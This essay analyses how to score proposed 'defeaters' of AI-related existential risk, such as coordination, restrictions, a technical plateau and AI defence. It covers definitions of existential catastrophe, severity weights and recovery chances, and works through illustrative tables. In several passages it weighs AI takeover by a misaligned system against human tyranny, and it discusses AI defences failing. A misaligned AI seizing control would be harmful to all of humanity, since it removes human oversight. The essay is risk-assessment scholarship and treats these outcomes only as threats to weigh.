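Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which counting catastrophes leads to the wrong choice. In it, small terrorist groups have bioweapons that could kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making the future 5% less valuable for as long as it lasts. A 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so the world government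 is scored as having no risk. MacAskill's simple model, described in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, includes that loss by multiplying the chance of surviving by the value of the future if humanity survives. The result is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without the world government and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it.

Comparing probabilities would be enough if nearly all likely futures were either very good or nearly worthless. Bostrom has said that the idea of existential risk is most useful in that case. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* defends a weaker claim, that most harmful lock-ins would leave the future less than a tenth as good as it would otherwise have been. Forethought replies that a permanent dictator could want anything from the worst possible society to the best. Several groups might also divide up the future's resources, and only some might waste their share. *David Althaus's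 Shortform* describes the risk of a totalitarian regime that controls "a non-trivial fraction of humanity's future". A regime that controlled a third of the future's resources and wasted them all would destroy only a third of the total value.

### What counts as an existential catastrophe

The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the possible definitions. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers four approaches:

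- Extinction: intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth dies out prematurely.
- Loss of value, judged afterwards: an event turns out to have destroyed a large fraction of the value of humanity's future.
- Loss of expected value, judged beforehand: given the evidence, an event destroys a large fraction of the value that the future would have on average.
- Loss of potential: an event destroys what humanity could have become. Bostrom and Ord both use versions of this.

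Greaves finds "potential" ambiguous. If it means the best future that is still possible, a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown destroys none of it. If it means how well things would go if humanity acted as wisely as possible, the definition leaves out many lock-ins, which are catastrophes because people will not act wisely. She concludes that the best reading of "potential" makes it equivalent to expected value. She prefers to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value, counting immediate, painless extinction as a loss of 100%. She suggests that "a large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%.

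The table applies the definitions to two tyrannies. Each destroys 90% of the future's value if it never ends, and almost none if it ends. The tyranny with a 1% chance of recovery is based on Greaves's example.

| Definition | 60% chance of recovery | 1% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| Value, judged afterwards | Counts if it never ends (40%) | Counts if it never ends (99%) |
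| Expected value, threshold of 50% | Doesn't count (36% lost) | Counts (89% lost) |
| Expected value, threshold of 90% | Doesn't count | Just misses |
| Potential, as the best future still possible | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |

Whether a tyranny that lasts for centuries, kills millions and then collapses counts as an existential catastrophe depends on the definition. It doesn't count if judged afterwards, but it does if judged beforehand by expected value, provided the evidence at the outset made recovery look very unlikely. Greaves suggests describing that case as an existential catastrophe followed by an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that raises the future's expected value about as much as a catastrophe lowers it.

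Even an enormously destructive war may not count as an existential catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley point out in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that, on Ord's definition, a disaster is not existential if humanity ever recovers, even after many millennia. They cite Ord's estimates of about a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war over the next century, and only a 0.1% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by one.

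A threshold also discards information. If the threshold is 50%, an event that destroys 49% of the future's expected value scores zero, while one that destroys 51% scores the same as extinction.

### Weighing the outcomes

A *severity weight* avoids the cut-off. It is the share of the future's value that an outcome destroys, with extinction set at 1. The expected loss from an outcome is

probability × chance of no recovery × severity weight

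If tyranny has a 10% chance of occurring and a 60% chance of ending in recovery, the chance of lasting tyranny is 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04. With a weight of 0.9, where extinction has a weight of 1, the score is 0.04 × 0.9 = 0.036, which is as bad as a 3.6% risk of extinction.

A weight above 1 means that the outcome is worse than extinction. A weight of 2 means that it is as much worse than extinction as the expected future is better, for instance because the regime keeps most people in misery. The expected loss is then 0.1 × 0.4 × 2 = 0.08, the same as for an 8% risk of extinction.

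Analysts should check whether a probability already accounts for recovery. In the earlier example of a century of coordination, the chance of capture was 18% and the chance of permanent tyranny was 4.5%. The 4.5% already excludes cases where society recovers, so multiplying it by the chance of no recovery would count recovery twice.

The next table compares three imaginary defeaters, each with one main danger. Permanent stagnation has a weight of 0.6. (If the yearly risks that accumulate during a plateau eventually kill everyone, that is extinction and has a weight of 1.)

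| Main danger | Probability | Probability that it happens and is permanent | Expected loss, tyranny weighted 0.9 | Expected loss, tyranny weighted 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyranny | 10% | 4% | 3.6% | 8% |
| Extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Stagnation | 15% | 7.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The defeater that risks tyranny ranks best of the three if tyranny has a weight of 0.9 and worst if the weight is 2, even with the same probabilities. It falls behind the defeater that risks stagnation when the weight passes 1.125, and behind the one that risks extinction when the weight passes 1.25. The defeater that risks stagnation is the most likely to go wrong, but it never ranks last once the outcomes are weighted.

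The original routes to catastrophe need weights too, because a takeover by misaligned AI might destroy more or less value than extinction. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. People who seize power are unusually likely to be callous or self-obsessed, and they may torture others out of sadism or revenge, which AI seems less likely to do. Davidson also expects developers to put a lot of effort into training AI to be kind. But a successful AI takeover would suggest that this training had failed, and a completely secure human ruler would have less reason to be cruel.

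Davidson calls *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* a rough research note, and a commenter on the LessWrong version recalls that several people who had considered the question reached the opposite conclusion. Which takeover is worse matters most for scoring worldwide coordination, which may reduce the risk of an AI takeover and increase the risk of a human one. If a human takeover is twice as bad, coordination has to lower the risk of AI takeover by two percentage points to offset each point it adds to the risk of permanent tyranny.

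### How the weights depend on moral views

People who put the most value on future generations usually reason that the future could contain an enormous number of people, that their lives would probably be good, and that more good lives make the world better. On this view, extinction is terrible mainly because it prevents those lives. A permanent tyranny that wastes most of the future is nearly as bad, but one that collapses after 300 years matters very little by comparison. Permanent stagnation gets a high weight if it keeps humanity small or confined to Earth.

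Others count mainly people who are alive now. Some of them think an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction is still terrible on this view, because it would kill eight billion people. Living under tyranny is probably less bad than dying, so its weight might be 0.5. But recovery after a century would come too late for almost everyone who counts, so a 10% chance of such a tyranny is a loss of 5%. That is more than the 3.6% in the earlier calculation, despite the lower weight.

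Stagnation matters little to this group unless they expect AI to extend their lives. Someone who accepts the life expectancies in Bostrom's simplest model, 40 years without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, would give permanent stagnation a weight of about 0.97.

Shulman and Thornley show that concern for people now alive is enough to justify much more spending against catastrophe. They consider a set of American programmes that includes vaccine prototypes, early detection of pathogens and AI safety research. They expect the programmes to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a disaster that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a disaster would kill at least five people in nine, so the programmes would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation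 uses, saving them is worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting that by 7% a year for ten years leaves $646 billion. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans who are already alive.

The weakest input is the 0.1 points, which Shulman and Thornley defend as a low bar without deriving it. The programmes would still break even for Americans now alive if the true figure were about 0.08. Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to one based on future generations, which would justify extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk that voters would reject. Their argument doesn't settle whether a defeater is worthwhile, though, because it puts a price on deaths, and a tyranny that killed few people would barely affect the calculation.

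A third group gives priority to preventing suffering and holds that happiness for some people can't make up for agony inflicted on others. One participant in the EA Forum's *Discussion Thread* (2025) argued that most people already want humanity to continue, so effective altruists should focus on preventing a future full of suffering. On this view, a cruel tyranny could have a weight far above 2, while a mild one might be less bad than a free society that tolerated great suffering. The weight of stagnation would depend on how much suffering it prolonged or prevented.

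People in this group may not see extinction as a loss of value, although few of them think anyone should cause it, since that would kill billions. If extinction's badness is close to zero, it can't serve as the unit for measuring everything else. Greaves accepts that such views need a different benchmark, which could be a specified amount of severe suffering. A measure that suits these views also has to count temporary disasters. In one of her examples, a sadist creates an astronomical number of tortured people this century, and life returns to normal after 2200. The formula gives this a loss of zero because humanity recovers.

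Severity weights have no obvious upper limit. Forethought observes that making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it ten times better, but making a hell ten times larger does seem to make it about ten times worse. Roughly 10²² star systems are within reach, so if one happy solar system were already close to the best possible outcome, the worst possible future could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best one is good. Any chance of that future above one in 10²² would then outweigh everything else in the score. Forethought treats this as a problem for the idea that goodness has an upper limit. An analyst who accepts such a limit should report the worst futures separately, because nobody can estimate such small probabilities.

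### The dispute over recovery

The chance of recovery is the most disputed input. If tyranny is given a weight of 0.9, a 10% chance of tyranny is a loss of 0.9% when the chance of recovery is 90%, and a loss of 8.1% when the chance of recovery is 10%.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of *What We Owe the Future*, Hanson argues that immortal rulers would not necessarily keep the same values. Cities, companies and nations can outlive any person, but their values change greatly, and individuals change their minds too. He thinks MacAskill's case needs one power to take over the world and keep its values stable. He doubts the scenario that makes this most plausible, in which a single AI rapidly overtakes everyone else. He expects that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would meet rival alien civilizations in about a billion years.

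Others argue that future rulers could remove the causes of change. Besides having AGI enforce a constitution, they might be able to alter minds directly. Forethought imagines Stalin surviving as software and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies of himself. A regime's supporters might also choose to make their own loyalty irreversible, to prove their devotion or because of social pressure. Hanson's examples are weak evidence against such permanence, since no city or company could restore an earlier copy of its leaders to check whether their values had changed. But the case for permanence also rests on untested technology, since nobody has built a mind that keeps its values for even a century.

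Even after a takeover, it may be hard to judge whether a society can recover. Greaves describes a dictatorship that AI has made permanent, but only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else could reasonably keep hoping for a successful revolt for the rest of history.

Extinction might also allow a kind of recovery. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilization if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives about a 50% chance that aliens will eventually settle this part of the universe. If each chance is 50% and they are independent, there is a 25% chance that the region stays empty. If the replacements were as good as humanity, extinction would then destroy only a quarter of the expected value. A permanent tyranny that destroyed 90% of the value and kept everyone else out would be 3.6 times as bad. The argument is much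 weaker for extinction caused by AI, because the AI would probably occupy the region.

The chance of recovering from a tyranny may also depend on how severe it is. Suppose half of possible tyrannies are brutal, with a weight of 2 and an 80% chance of recovery because people revolt. The other half are milder, with a weight of 0.6 and a 40% chance of recovery. The average chance of recovery is 60% and the average weight is 1.3. If the chance of tyranny is 10%, using these averages gives an expected loss of 5.2%, while calculating each kind separately gives 3.8%. Using averages would instead understate the loss if the most brutal rulers were also the hardest to remove.

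### Reporting both scores

In an unweighted score, a mild dictatorship counts as much as the death of everyone. Weighting outcomes by severity avoids this, but a debatable moral judgment can then obscure a large probability of disaster. Analysts should therefore publish both scores, along with the chance of recovery, so that readers can substitute their own inputs.

It is better to give a separate result for each moral view than to average them. Averaging requires a common unit for what is at stake on different views, and Forethought notes that philosophers have not agreed on one. If the same defeater ranks first on every view, nobody needs to settle the moral question. If not, the most useful number is the weight at which the ranking changes. For the imaginary defeater that risks tyranny, the report would give a 10% chance of tyranny, a 4% chance of permanent tyranny, and an expected loss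 of 3.6% or 8% depending on the weight. It would add that a 5% risk of extinction becomes preferable when the weight exceeds 1.25.

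## Scoring five defeaters side by side

The five candidate defeaters differ in how likely they are to succeed, how much they leak, which routes they open and what a failed attempt would do. To compare them, we need the same kinds of input for each over the same period, here the next century. The inputs below are all illustrative. Some come from the ranges in earlier examples, and the rest are guesses.

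### The inputs

The starting value of r is 20%, including any tyranny that would happen without the defeater. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that leaders of AI companies, including Altman, Amodei and Musk, have mentioned figures of about 10% to 25% in interviews.

Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous should also expect more leaks and worse failures. The table therefore gives the leak, l, as a share of r, and f as a multiple of r. For example, if r is 20%, a leak share of 15% means l is 3%, and a multiple of 1.05 means f is 21%. Each cell has a low, a central and a high value.

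| Defeater | s | Share of r that leaks | h | f as a multiple of r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 5 / 20 / 50% | 5 / 15 / 40% | 1 / 5 / 25% | 0.95 / 1.05 / 1.2 |
| Restrictions | 10 / 30 / 60% | 15 / 35 / 60% | 1 / 3 / 15% | 0.9 / 1.15 / 1.4 |
| Technical plateau | – | 5 / 10 / 30% | 1 / 9.5 / 39% | – |
| Stabilization | 5 / 15 / 40% | 5 / 10 / 30% | 1 / 10 / 40% | 1 / 1.1 / 1.3 |
| AI defence | 10 / 20 / 50% | 30 / 50 / 80% | 1 / 2 / 15% | 0.9 / 1 / 1.2 |

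The plateau comes from technical limits, so nobody can attempt it and it has no s or f. A government-enforced halt counts as coordination or a restriction.

Coordination's central h is close to the 4.5% risk of permanent capture over a century. Its low value assumes that strong rivals survive, and its high value is near the top of what the historical record allows. The multiples of r for restrictions come from the displacement example, where a failed restriction raised the risk from 14% to 16% or 20%. The plateau's values of h come from compounding yearly background risks of 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.5% over a century. Stabilization's 10% is a 40% chance of lock-in multiplied by a 25% chance that the locked-in values are bad. AI defence leaks the most because some weapons are much easier to build than to stop.

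The values of s are the least reliable. A 20% chance of worldwide coordination is high if an AI arms control treaty is as unlikely as Kyle Chan thinks, though a disaster could make one more likely.

### The results when r is 20%

The next table applies the two formulas to the central inputs. The break-even h is the opened risk at which the defeater stops helping. For an attempt, it is

([r − (1 − s)f]/s − l)/(1 − l)

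For coordination, failed attempts contribute 0.8 × 21 = 16.8 points. That leaves 3.2 points before the total reaches 20%, so the risk after success can be as high as 3.2/0.2 = 16%. Leaks account for 3 of those 16 points, so h can be at most 13/0.97 = 13.4%. For the plateau, the break-even h is (r − l)/(1 − l).

| Defeater | Risk if it holds | Risk of trying | Break-even h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 3 + 0.97 × 5 = 7.9% | 0.2 × 7.9 + 0.8 × 21 = 18.4% | 13.4% |
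| Restrictions | 7 + 0.93 × 3 = 9.8% | 0.3 × 9.8 + 0.7 × 23 = 19.0% | 6.5% |
| Technical plateau | 2 + 0.98 × 9.5 = 11.3% | – | 18.4% |
| Stabilization | 2 + 0.98 × 10 = 11.8% | 0.15 × 11.8 + 0.85 × 22 = 20.5% | 6.8% |
| AI defence | 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 11.8% | 0.2 × 11.8 + 0.8 × 20 = 18.4% | 11.1% |

All five defeaters make the world safer if they hold, but three of the four attempts lower the risk by less than two points, and the fourth raises it. The attempts do so little to lower the risk because most of them fail.

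These scores give all catastrophes the same severity weight. If all of coordination's h comes from permanent tyranny, attempting coordination is worthwhile as long as tyranny's weight is below about 2.7. The plateau's h counts only disasters during the century. If stagnation also has a 10% chance of becoming permanent, and permanent stagnation has the severity weight of 0.6 used earlier, the plateau's score rises from 11.3% to about 17%.

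### Which input matters most

Changing one input at a time from its low to its high value shows where better evidence would help most.

| Defeater | Most important input | Score as that input changes | Score with all inputs at their best or worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | s | 20.3% to 14.4% | 10.5% to 27.5% |
| Restrictions | f | 15.5% to 22.5% | 9.6% to 27.7% |
| Technical plateau | h | 3.0% to 40.2% | 2.0% to 42.7% |
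| Stabilization | h | 19.1% to 24.9% | 12.8% to 33.0% |
| AI defence | f | 16.8% to 21.6% | 12.5% to 26.3% |

For coordination, the chance of success matters slightly more than the danger of tyranny, which moves the score from 17.6% to 22.3%. The score for restrictions depends mainly on whether a failed attempt puts careless developers ahead or gives safety researchers useful time. The score for AI defence depends mostly on whether a failed defence leaves a false sense of safety. These results depend on the ranges, so someone who was sure of s but had no idea about h would get a different answer.

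Every range in the last column includes 20%, so the inputs don't establish that any of the five makes the world safer. In the worst cases, a better chance of success can make the attempt more dangerous. If coordination has a 25% h and a 40% leak share, for example, success carries a 31% risk, more than failure does.

### Why people who agree about tyranny can disagree about coordination

Suppose two people accept all the central inputs except r. One puts it at 5% and the other at 60%.

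| Defeater | If it holds, r = 5% | Trying, r = 5% | Break-even h, r = 5% | If it holds, r = 60% | Trying, r = 60% | Break-even h, r = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination | 5.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% | 13.6% | 53.1% | 42.9% |
| Restrictions | 4.7% | 5.4% | 1.5% | 23.4% | 55.3% | 22.8% |
| Technical plateau | 10.0% | – | 4.5% | 14.9% | – | 57.4% |
| Stabilization | 10.5% | 6.2% | 1.7% | 15.4% | 58.4% | 21.3% |
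| AI defence | 4.5% | 4.9% | 2.6% | 31.4% | 54.3% | 42.9% |

If each defeater holds, AI defence is the safest of the five for the first person and the most dangerous for the second, while coordination moves from third place to first. The ranking changes because a higher r increases the leaks but leaves h unchanged. AI defence has the lowest h, which helps it most when r is low, but it lets through half of the original risk, so it is the worst of the five when r is high. The plateau and stabilization leak less than coordination but create about twice as much new risk, so coordination is still slightly safer at 60%.

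The first person should attempt only AI defence, and even that barely helps. The second should attempt any of the four, preferably coordination. They agree that coordination carries a 5% risk from opened routes, but the first can accept at most 3.3% and the second up to 42.9%. Much of the argument about side risks is between people who agree on the size of a risk but differ on how much they can accept, and evidence about inspectorates would not settle it.

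The first person should also prefer building AI over a permanent plateau, because the plateau's 10% risk is twice r. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly finds that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though its author calls any such estimate very speculative.

In practice, the two would probably disagree about more than r. Someone who puts r at 60% usually thinks alignment is very hard, so they should also expect AI defences to fail more often and permanent dictatorship to be less likely.

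### Coordination with stronger safeguards

Suppose negotiators make the treaty easier to leave, limit what inspectors can see and let the powers over researchers expire. These safeguards reduce h from 5% to 2%, but they also make cheating easier, which raises the leak share from 15% to 30%.

When r is 20%, the two changes almost cancel, and the risk if coordination holds is 6 + 0.94 × 2 = 7.9%, the same as before. When r is 5%, the risk if coordination holds falls from 5.7% to 3.5%, and the risk of trying falls from 5.3% to 4.9%, which makes the attempt worthwhile. When r is 60%, the risk if coordination holds rises from 13.6% to 19.6%. So people who are less worried about AI should want the safeguards most, while people who are very worried may see them as dangerous loopholes.

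Safeguards could also make governments more willing to sign. When r is 60%, raising the chance of success from 20% to about 23% makes up for the extra leaks. So someone who fears AI above all else may still have good reason to accept a weaker treaty.

### Scoring two defeaters together

Governments could attempt coordination and AI defence at the same time. Suppose the two succeed or fail independently, and that each reduces the other's leaks. If both hold, coordination lets through 15% of the original risk and the defences stop half of that, so l is 1.5%. The combined h is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98 = 6.9%. With r at 20%, there are four possible outcomes:

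| Outcome | Probability | Risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 4% | 8.3% | 0.3 points |
| Only coordination holds | 16% | 7.9% | 1.3 points |
| Only AI defence holds | 16% | 12.3% | 2.0 points |
| Neither holds | 64% | 21.0% | 13.4 points |

With both attempts, the total risk is 17.0%, compared with 18.4% for either alone. The benefit comes from having a second chance if one attempt fails. When both hold, the risk is slightly higher than with coordination alone, because the defences add more risk than they remove.

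The pair becomes much more dangerous if the inspectorate runs the defences, because whoever captured it would control AI police as well as the world's chips. If that raised the combined h to 25%, the risk when both succeed would be 26.1%. The total risk would rise only to 17.7%, because the two rarely succeed together. But if each had an 80% chance of success, the total would be 20.8%, which is worse than doing nothing. It would be 9.4% if the defences were run separately. Who controls the defences therefore matters more as success becomes more likely.

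AI defence can also close a route to catastrophe that another defeater opens. If existing AI helped to halve the yearly background risk during a plateau, and also halved the leaks, the plateau's risk over the century would fall from 11.3% to 7.7%, including the 2% risk from the defences themselves.

### Common errors and which way they push the answer

The examples in the table use the central inputs with r at 20%, unless they give another figure.

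| Error | Example | Which side it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Counting tyranny on one side only | Leaving 2 points of tyranny out of r lowers it to 18%, so coordination at 18.4% looks harmful | Against the defeater if only h includes tyranny, for it if only r does |
| Treating an unknown h as zero | Stabilization falls from 20.5% to 19.0% and looks worth trying | For the defeater |
| Treating any side risk as decisive | An analyst rejects coordination, although trying it lowers the risk by 1.6 points | Against the defeater |
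| Leaving out failed attempts | Coordination appears to lower the risk to 7.9% instead of 18.4% | For the defeater, unless even a failed attempt helps |
| Combining different time spans | An analyst compares r over five centuries with h over one | For the defeater if r covers the longer period, against it if h does |
| Hiding severity inside probability | An analyst halves the chance of tyranny because it is less bad than extinction, then also gives it a weight of 0.5 | For the defeater if the weight is below 1, against it if above |

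The time-span error can be large. Aird (2020), who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, converts the philosopher John Leslie's 30% risk of extinction over five centuries to 6.9% per century. Using 30% as r for one century would overstate the risk more than fourfold. Dividing 30% by five is a reasonable approximation, but this method works badly for larger risks.

Adding up the 24 catastrophe scores in the Delphi study to get r would be a similar mistake. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring the chance of at least one catastrophe from those scores, because they didn't ask the experts for that chance and the outcomes are probably correlated.

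### Are the numbers too unreliable to use?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of r. A forecaster can justify a probability with past cases, a reliable theory or personal judgment. Asteroid forecasters can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out what a large one would do. Forecasters of extinction by AI have no comparable past cases and no such theory, so they can only use personal judgment.

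That judgment varies widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more. Participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Track records can't show who is right about very unlikely events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability, and another who knows them too but never reports less than 1%. Under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first was better. They also argue, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that doesn't rest on somebody's guess.

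Their criticism applies even more strongly to s, f and h, which have attracted far less study than r. Splitting a risk into parts doesn't necessarily produce agreement either. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* notes that reviewers who used Carlsmith's six conditions got results that differed by about six orders of magnitude. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that no standard method exists for calculating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose 10% estimate appears in Aird's database, said he would give different numbers if asked again.

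More data on present harms might not help. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend in deaths caused by AI would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but the trend would describe today's systems, not the future ones people fear.

Some critics go further and argue that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and known mechanisms, so any number for AI doom is invalid (a view included in *Why They Disagree*, a 2025 catalogue of arguments about AI risk). This standard is too strict, because people have to make decisions about unprecedented events. Narayanan and Kapoor largely accept that one can assign probabilities to such events, but they object to using poorly supported ones in policy.

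*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because others can check whose predictions about AI progress come true. This is a good reason to forecast AI capabilities, but those checks don't show who is right about extinction. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay makes a stronger reply, that uncertainty weakens the case against restrictions as well as the case for them. The essay says that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is itself a claim about probability. If r is too uncertain to justify a restriction, h and f may also be too uncertain to rule one out.

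Another reader points out that r has no clear baseline. We can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. But AI companies make their systems more controllable partly because customers want that, so a world without safety work is unrealistic. An analyst can avoid some of this difficulty by stating which safety measures would continue without the defeater.

Single central values also hide how lopsided the uncertainty is. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that averages mislead when inputs are uncertain across several orders of magnitude. He calculates a 1.6% risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but prefers to show the whole distribution. But the average of h is the right input for choosing the option with the lowest expected risk, and it can be much higher than the central value. If coordination's h is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 25%, the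 average is 10.3%, and the risk of trying rises from 18.4% to 19.4%, which removes most of the benefit even though the middle value is still 5%.

### Deciding with less precise numbers, or none

Judging whether an input is above or below its break-even value is easier than estimating it exactly. With the other inputs at their central values, somebody deciding about coordination needs to judge only whether h is above or below 13.4%. More precise estimates are worth the effort only if the decision changes across plausible combinations of inputs, in which case the input to study is the one that changes it.

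No number is necessary when one option does at least as well as another on every route, as the Halt does in MIRI's ratings. Sienicki and Sienicki trace each path to catastrophe step by step and ask which barrier could stop it, but decline to estimate the probability of extinction. They add that blocking one path doesn't show that the overall risk has fallen until somebody has checked for alternative paths and shared weaknesses. For a defeater, this means looking for the routes it opens.

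Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one. The first reader adds that these policies should also help if the risk is high. Repairing software and improving indoor air probably pass both tests, since neither requires a powerful new authority. Barnett and Scher argue that an Off Switch would be valuable even to people who don't worry about alignment, because it would also help against terrorism and geopolitical instability. But the wrong people could still gain control of an unused switch, so it passes only if its safeguards are good.

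These methods don't help when an option reduces one grave risk and increases another. A government that has to choose is then comparing the risks, even if it doesn't write the comparison down. If it accepts the other central inputs but refuses to attempt coordination for fear of opening routes to other catastrophes, it is acting as if h were above 13.4%, or as if those catastrophes were much worse than extinction.
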